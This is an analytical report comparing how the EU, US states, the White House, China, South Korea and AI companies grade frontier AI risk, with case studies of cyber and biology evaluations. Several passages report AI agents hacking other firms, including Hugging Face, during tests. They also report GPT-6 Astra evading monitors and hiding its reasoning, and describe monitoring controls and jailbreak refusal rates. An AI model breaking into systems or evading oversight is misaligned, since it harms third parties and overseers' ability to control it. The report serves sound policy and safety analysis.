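The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies those levels, or at least a method for setting them. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models.

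A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risk. It must finish the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.

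Next, the signatory identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It may express these estimates as ranges of percentages and euros or as words such as "moderate".

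The signatory then defines its measurable tiers. Each definition must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to the model's tendencies or to estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. On a hypothetical scale for cyberattacks, a model reaches tier 1 if it can break into a poorly defended network and tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended one. A company whose model has reached tier 2 must already have defined tier 3 and described in general terms the safeguards that tier 3 would require. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy in 2025 but has signed the Code.

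For the four compulsory risks, a signatory cannot replace tiers with another kind of criterion. It therefore needs a tier for cyberattacks even if, like Anthropic, it has no cyberattack threshold in its own policy. But the Code lets companies choose the cut-off points, so two signatories could define tier 2 very differently and both comply, provided each could justify its choice.

Reaching a tier doesn't settle whether a model may go on the market. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests have underestimated the model, its abilities improve later, or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment. This rule is firmer than Anthropic's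 current policy on pausing, although the signatory still judges what is acceptable.

The signatory gives its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It compares the risks with and without safeguards and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also includes any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for having used none. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a replacement is imminent.

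The company must report to the AI Office but doesn't need its approval before release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version on time.

Some of the Code's requirements are much more precise than its rules on tiers. Security must withstand insider threats and attacks by at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is normally two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

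### Signatories and the rest

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign. No major Chinese developer appears on the list.

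A company that provides a systemic-risk model but has not signed the Code of Practice must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Article 55 doesn't mention tiers, so the company could in principle satisfy the Commission without using them. It would still have to show that it had evaluated the model and dealt with its risks.

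Under the Act, a company is legally presumed to have met its duties only if it complies with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised). European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. For now, the Code is the most developed route to compliance, but the AI Office can still find that a company that signed it has broken the law.

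### When the two scales disagree

Suppose that a museum uses a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to sort old photographs by subject. A recruitment firm trains a small model that only ranks job applicants, using 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 50,000 times less. Another firm ranks applicants with the large model. In the table, each system first went on sale in autumn 2026.

| Case | Model scale | Use scale | Enforceable in December 2026 |
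|---|---|---|---|
| Large model sorts photographs | Systemic risk | Minimal | The developer's duties for the model |
| Small model ranks applicants | Outside the scale, since the model is not general-purpose | High-risk | None of the duties specific to high-risk systems |
| Large model ranks applicants | Systemic risk | High-risk | The developer's duties for the model |

Both grades are correct. The large model could help someone attack a power grid no matter how the museum uses it, and the small one could unfairly deny thousands of people a job even though it can do nothing else. A single combined grade would hide one of these risks. The duties also fall on different companies, since the large model's developer is responsible for its systemic risk and the recruitment firms for their ranking systems.

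The AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most systems. But under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the system if the same corporate group develops them.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The Act's rules have been taking effect in stages, and the Omnibus changed the later dates.

| Rules | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
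| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Enforceable |
| Bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Enforceable |
| Duties for general-purpose models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for older models | 2 August 2027 | Not yet enforceable |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | Enforceable |
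| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | Not yet enforceable |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | Not yet enforceable |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards for high-risk systems and the late establishment of the national authorities that would oversee them. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The EU has had trouble turning its list of sensitive uses into requirements that companies can follow, even though such a list may look simpler than a test of a model's capabilities.

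For some systems, the postponement may be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The recruitment firm in the example could start selling its ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling new copies of the same version without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

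The model rules, by contrast, are already in use. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

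In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a first test of these powers, involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that the AI Office was investigating both companies after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. Both companies have signed the Code, so its five-day reporting deadline would ordinarily have applied if the hacks counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, regardless of the tiers the companies had assigned to their models.

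## How do the United States, China and South Korea grade AI risk?

In the United States, California and New York use compute and revenue to decide which developers to regulate, then let each developer choose its own capability thresholds. South Korea combines a list of sensitive uses with a compute test. Neither country has written capability thresholds for advanced models into law. China's government has published a general risk scale as guidance, and a Chinese research laboratory applies a separate scale with yellow and red lines.

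### California's two tests

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI.

The first test is compute. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later training by the developer. For example, a model that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its original training run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in reinforcement learning (training by reward) would qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

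The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of the risks from using their models internally. The legislators wanted to spare smaller companies but acknowledged that these might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

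Neither test measures danger. That comes in with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
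- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude a lot of harm. Suppose a model commits 500 unrelated frauds by itself, each costing the victim $4 million. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Anterola and colleagues have this problem when they use California's figure as a benchmark for cybercrime, because they estimate total damage per year. The second condition also excludes a cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model, although OpenAI's "High" threshold can cover a model that makes such attacks much easier to scale.

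California's law is stricter than the companies' frameworks in one respect. The law disregards information that a model gives out if people can find substantially the same information in a source other than a foundation model, so it doesn't count if a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions. The three leading companies' frameworks let them take rivals' models into account.

### How California enforces a company's own framework

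A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including security for unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the thresholds for identifying potentially catastrophic capabilities. Tiers are optional, since the thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The law does not name any capability that must trigger a safeguard, and it does not forbid the release of a model that has crossed a threshold. Two companies could set quite different thresholds and both comply, as they could under the EU's Code of Practice.

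The law makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer may also change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model was approaching a threshold could therefore raise the threshold before the model reached it.

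This arrangement gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break and the law penalises broken commitments more clearly than weak ones. A company that promises to stop training at a stated test score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to use its judgement. However, publication lets customers, journalists and legislators see which companies have promised very little.

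SB 53 also has two provisions that could bring its rules closer to other standards and laws. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. If a federal definition is consistent with the law's purposes, the department must align with it. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Neither provision would produce a shared capability threshold, because the definitions under review concern only compute and developer size.

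### New York's rewrite

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a rather different bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one or its output.

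Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March 2026. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that takes its main definitions from California almost word for word.

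| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, from 1 January 2027 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Which developers have the fullest duties? | Those that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
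| What is a catastrophe? | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same as New York's final version |
| Is there a release ban? | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| When must developers report an incident? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
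| What is the maximum penalty? | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

New York now matches California in the first four rows. Its new definition of catastrophe covers some events that the old one did not and excludes others that the old one could have covered. An attack that killed 60 people would have fallen below the old casualty threshold but exceeds the new one. Thirty separate poisonings with a chemical weapon, each killing four people, could have met the old definition, which did not require the 120 deaths to come from one incident, but would not meet the new one. The final version also adds a model's escape from human control as a separate route to catastrophe.

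Most of the other changes weakened the law. New York dropped its release ban, its requirement for repeatable tests and its rule on distilled models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The benefit is that companies can largely write one framework for both New York and California. Developers must also now send New York regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as they must in California.

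The two states' laws still differ on how quickly companies must report incidents. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but otherwise New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. A company can satisfy both by meeting New York's deadline. New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, renew every two years, and share the cost of running the scheme. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can make rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements, so the two laws could diverge again.

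These laws were unusually easy to align because both already used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, neither contained capability tiers, and New York could copy California's finished text before its own scheme was running. The states agreed on definitions in less than a year. But they did not have to agree on how to test a model or how much help with a weapon is too much, which is where the company scales differ most.

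### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between the US federal government and six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The accord covers AI in general, which the president prefers to call "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

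The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The article lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the signatory. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

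None of these commitments defines a risk tier, a capability threshold or a test. The "minimum" standards are internal, and the published commitments do not require the companies to choose the same ones. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as described and still have no shared scale for judging whether they are strong enough. The companies have also set no deadline for completing the audits.

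A separate federal testing scheme may contain a threshold that outsiders cannot see. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), describes a framework that the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the framework includes a classified threshold. The secrecy may be justified, since a detailed threshold for cyberattacks could help attackers. But if this account is right, nobody outside the scheme can compare the threshold with the companies' own or check whether it has changed.

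### China's official scale

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is official guidance and creates no legal duties. It grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely severe, based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it, and how advanced its abilities are.

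The Chinese scale combines a model's capability with the sensitivity of its use, while the EU mostly grades the two separately. Suppose a small office uses a model to translate its correspondence, and a national hospital network uses the same model to translate instructions for patients. The hospital system would deserve a higher grade because mistakes could injure people and many more people depend on it. A very capable system with few users and a mediocre one with millions could end up on the same level.

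The framework gives principles for grading but no numerical cut-offs, so two careful assessors could disagree. China's binding rules on generative AI use a different criterion, social influence. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of services offered to the public that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. These requirements can apply to a service even if it would be of no use to someone building a weapon.

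### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a separate *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It is a research document, so its red lines are not Chinese government policy. It is structured more like the American companies' frameworks than the official Chinese scale.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) explains how to set red lines and yellow lines. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes. Yellow lines are specific scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes, and are meant to give early warning. Analysts define both by considering the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable harm.

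The two lines create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. Suspension is a stronger consequence than any in SB 53, but it is voluntary.

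The laboratory applied the scale to 18 models available by July 2025, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model appears to follow its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models reached it for self-replication or strategic deception. These results are well over a year old and are weak evidence about current models.

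The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed study of the threats. Its tests for these risks measured both what a model knew about hazardous biology and chemistry and how often it refused to share that knowledge. As with xAI's limit on restricted queries, a good result may therefore reflect only reliable refusal, which someone can remove by retraining the model if its weights are public.

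The laboratory also studied collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud, but did not assign it a zone. It reasoned that collusion is a systemic risk that cannot be assessed from the capabilities of individual models alone. Any scale that grades one model at a time has the same problem, including those of the American companies.

### South Korea's two tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has separate tests for uses and for large models, as the EU's law does. But it has no tier of banned practices, and its duties are lighter.

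The first test identifies "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in an area the act lists, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring or loan decisions. The company reviews its own system first and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. If the system is high-impact, the company must tell users, manage the risks, provide for human oversight, and keep records of its safety measures. It must also have a plan for explaining the system's results as far as technically possible.

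The second test is cumulative training compute, for which the government's decree under the act sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Further criteria, such as the state of the technology and the degree of risk, limit which systems above the threshold are covered. Companies with covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry. The act does not divide these systems into capability levels or define catastrophe by a number of casualties or an amount of damage.

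Fines under the act are at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. The ministry's orders and harm to its reputation are likely to affect a large developer more than the fine.

South Korea, California and New York now use almost the same compute threshold but attach different duties to it. A company with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is exempt from the two American states' framework requirement because its revenue is too low. South Korea's compute test has no exemption for small companies.

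The table applies the six questions to each scheme. The White House accord is included for comparison, although it is not a scale. South Korea has two rows because its two tests are independent, and one system can meet both.

| Scheme | What does it grade? | In what unit? | At what trigger? | On what evidence? | By whose decision? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models and developers | Operations and revenue; developers choose the unit for capabilities | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; over $500 million for the fullest duties | Training and financial records; the developer's risk assessments | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days |
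| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Models and developers | The same as California | The same as California | The same as California | The developer, with a state office and the attorney general | Similar to California, with registration and a 72-hour deadline |
| White House accord | Nothing | None | None | Reports by auditors | The company and its board | Voluntary controls, audits and board review |
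| China's official framework | AI systems in use | Setting, ability and scale of use | Five levels described in words | Judgement on the three factors | No binding decision-maker | Guidance on managing the risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Models | Test results in each risk area | A yellow line and a red line | Experiments and threat scenarios | Whoever applies the framework | Monitoring, then controlled deployment, then suspension |
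| South Korea, high-impact AI | Uses | Effect on life, safety and rights | Significant effect in a listed area | The company's review of its system | The company, with confirmation by the ministry on request | Notice to users, risk management and human oversight |
| South Korea, compute test | AI systems | FLOP, with further criteria | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Training records and the further criteria | The company, under the ministry's rules | Risk management, incident response and reports to the ministry |

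## What happens when several scales are applied to the same model?

In spring 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated company network. Mythos Preview took over the network more often. But OpenAI graded GPT-5.5 "High" for cyberattacks, which triggered a set of safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

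### One test range, two policies

Taking over the simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished in one of ten.

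Three successes against one is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at hacking. If the models were equally able and had four successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this wide 58% of the time. The contrast with OpenAI's earlier models is more informative, since GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 never finished the range. OpenAI had treated both as High.

Because GPT-5.5 was graded High, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors and investigated suspicious users. OpenAI also restricted large-scale searches for software flaws and let security professionals apply for a version with fewer limits. To rule out its "Critical" grade, the company had GPT-5.5 spend several days looking for flaws in hardened, widely used software. The model found credible leads but did not produce a complete working attack.

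Anterola and colleagues trace how version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards undecided, and how version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic still tested the model's cyber abilities, separately from the tests under the policy. Because of those abilities, the company decided against a general release, although no rule in the policy required the restriction. It gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

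One commentary, *Claude Mythos the system card*, raises the possibility that leaving cyber out of Anthropic's scaling policy was a mistake, given that Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it published version 3.0. It also raises a less flattering possibility, that Anthropic saw it could not safely release such models under current conditions and moved the problem out of the policy. Whatever the reason, Anthropic could have lifted the restriction without breaking the policy.

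In a later round of AISI tests, described in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had solved before. Neither range had active defenders, so these results cannot show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

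### Astra and the Critical grade

OpenAI first reported its doubts about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, before the model had a release date. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had found that Astra, in expert-led tests, discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

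The Critical grade covered unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as misuse, so OpenAI needed safeguards inside the company before release. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every task Astra performed as an agent. A monitor could interrupt the model if its reasoning or actions looked dangerous.

The grade did not cause all of the delays. The two-week training pause, which affected some of Astra's training, came after AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for their training environment. It restarted a large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

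OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the grade. Ordinary users got the model, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters had to stop the remaining 8.5%.

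OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's other tests.

AISI published outside evidence for the grade in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November and also graded Critical, solved it in all 12, at a median cost of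 $168.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. OpenAI had graded it High, along with the two smaller models in its family (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). On this network, an independent test therefore separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's own scale, which is better support for a tier boundary than most AI scales have.

AISI said the results supported the Critical grade for both Astra models. But it had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore supports OpenAI's assessment of what Astra can do, but doesn't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

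Another outside test was less clear-cut. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Someone with only this result might reasonably have hesitated to call Astra Critical.

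| Model | Company's cyber grade | Result on AISI's network | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | High | The Last Ones: no success | General users, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | The Last Ones: 3 of 10; newer version, 6 of 10 | Selected partners |
| GPT-5.5 | High | The Last Ones: 1 of 10; later, 3 of 10 | General users, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Zero Energy: no success | General users, with safeguards |
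| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | General users, with limits on advanced cyber work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | General users, with safeguards |

### Later Claude and Gemini models

Anthropic has since made the improvised restriction on Mythos Preview a regular way of releasing models. It released its next-generation model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The two forms have the same hazard but could fall in different tiers on a scale of risk.

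Claude Mythos 5.2 has no cyber grade under Anthropic's scaling policy. But the EU's Code of Practice requires Anthropic to have cyber tiers, and Anthropic also tests its models against a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The EU's AI Office could therefore have a cyber tier for a model that looks ungraded in the scaling policy.

Google DeepMind's framework classifies each Gemini 4 model by whether it has reached a single critical level for cyberattacks. Two Gemini models that differ as much as GPT-5.5 and Astra could therefore have the same classification. Google DeepMind publishes the results for its most advanced models in safety reports and summarises them in model cards.

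The next table applies six schemes to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. The first row shows a decision OpenAI made, and the others are inferences from each scheme's published wording.

| Scheme | Grade for GPT-6 Astra | Reason | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Critical | OpenAI's assessment | Safeguards during development and before release |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably Tier 3 | Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical | Safeguards that California can hold OpenAI to |
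| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably the critical level | Likely to add expected harm at severe scale | Security at level 2+ and a safety case before external release |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly systemic risk | Training compute, or equivalent capabilities | Evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports |
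| California's SB 53 | No grade | No capability tiers in the law | A published framework, which OpenAI must follow |

Anyone who asked for Astra's risk tier without naming a scale could get "the highest", "systemic" or "none", and each answer could be correct.

### Biology and the benefit of the doubt

In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other software, a precautionary grade because the company could not rule out a danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided to "treat" the launch as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI used the same verb for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 about a year later.

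The evidence on GPT-5.5 shows why a company might prefer that verb. The model beat the median expert at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. It scored below the experts' combined baseline on a test of published laboratory procedures, and had little ability to predict which of several similar proteins would work. On a test of practical knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts' 80% baseline, but GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation for each answer, scored just under 82%. None of these tests measures whether a novice could make a weapon, so OpenAI had to judge from indirect evidence.

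Anthropic was more direct about Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model had crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons (help with known weapons) but not the second (replacing rare experts). OpenAI's High is worded similarly to Anthropic's first threshold, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are not necessarily equals, because a company that "treats" a model as High may have less evidence of danger than one that judges that its model has the ability.

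The difference has little effect on safeguards, since a precautionary High brings the same duties as a proven one. The main argument for precautionary grades is that they put safeguards in place without waiting for proof that a chatbot can help with a biological weapon, because waiting could do great harm. The drawback is that models reach High early, so later improvements may not change their grade. ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 all have the same biology grade, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal between July 2025 and July 2026.

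Outside tests can show some of what the grade leaves out. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological risks, found no distinct step change in the model's biological capabilities compared with earlier models in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*. It also tested the model with different safeguards. An early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests on one sensitive test. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and a week later received an updated version, which refused every request on that test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. The model's underlying knowledge was the same in each case, so a hazard grade would not have changed with the safeguards.

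### Conflicts that change safeguards

A missing category has the most direct effect, because a company's policy requires no safeguards for a threshold it doesn't include. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, but another company with the same gap might have released a similar model to everyone without violating its policy. Customers are the most likely to be misled, because "no threshold crossed" sounds reassuring even when the policy has no threshold for cyber risk, as was the case here. Competitors that do have a cyber tier face extra requirements. OpenAI had to explain its Critical grade publicly and protect Astra during development. Anthropic's scaling policy would not have required either step for an equally capable Claude model.

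Even when companies agree about the danger, it matters that they respond to it differently. OpenAI offered Astra, which had its highest cyber grade, to the public with limits, while Anthropic gave only a few partners access to Mythos Preview, which had no cyber grade. A regulator who assumed that a higher grade meant tighter access would wrongly conclude that Astra was more restricted than Mythos Preview.

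The burden of strict consequences falls partly on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and sometimes tasks that did not appear to involve security. If a competitor's policy attaches fewer duties to the same ability, some of those users have a reason to switch, and the company with the weaker rule gains their business.

The strength of evidence a company requires affects when its safeguards start. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. A company that required firm proof could have kept working under its ordinary controls for those 25 days. Acting earlier delays work, and the delay may prove unnecessary if later tests clear the model.

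Two careful testers can disagree because they give a model different resources. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each attempt on The Last Ones, and expected recent models to do even better with more. A company that stopped at a tenth of that amount might honestly report that its model could not finish. AISI also saw large gains between two versions of Mythos Preview, so a grade based on an early version may be too low for a later release. Regulators who see only the final grade would struggle to notice either problem.

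### Conflicts that mostly change labels

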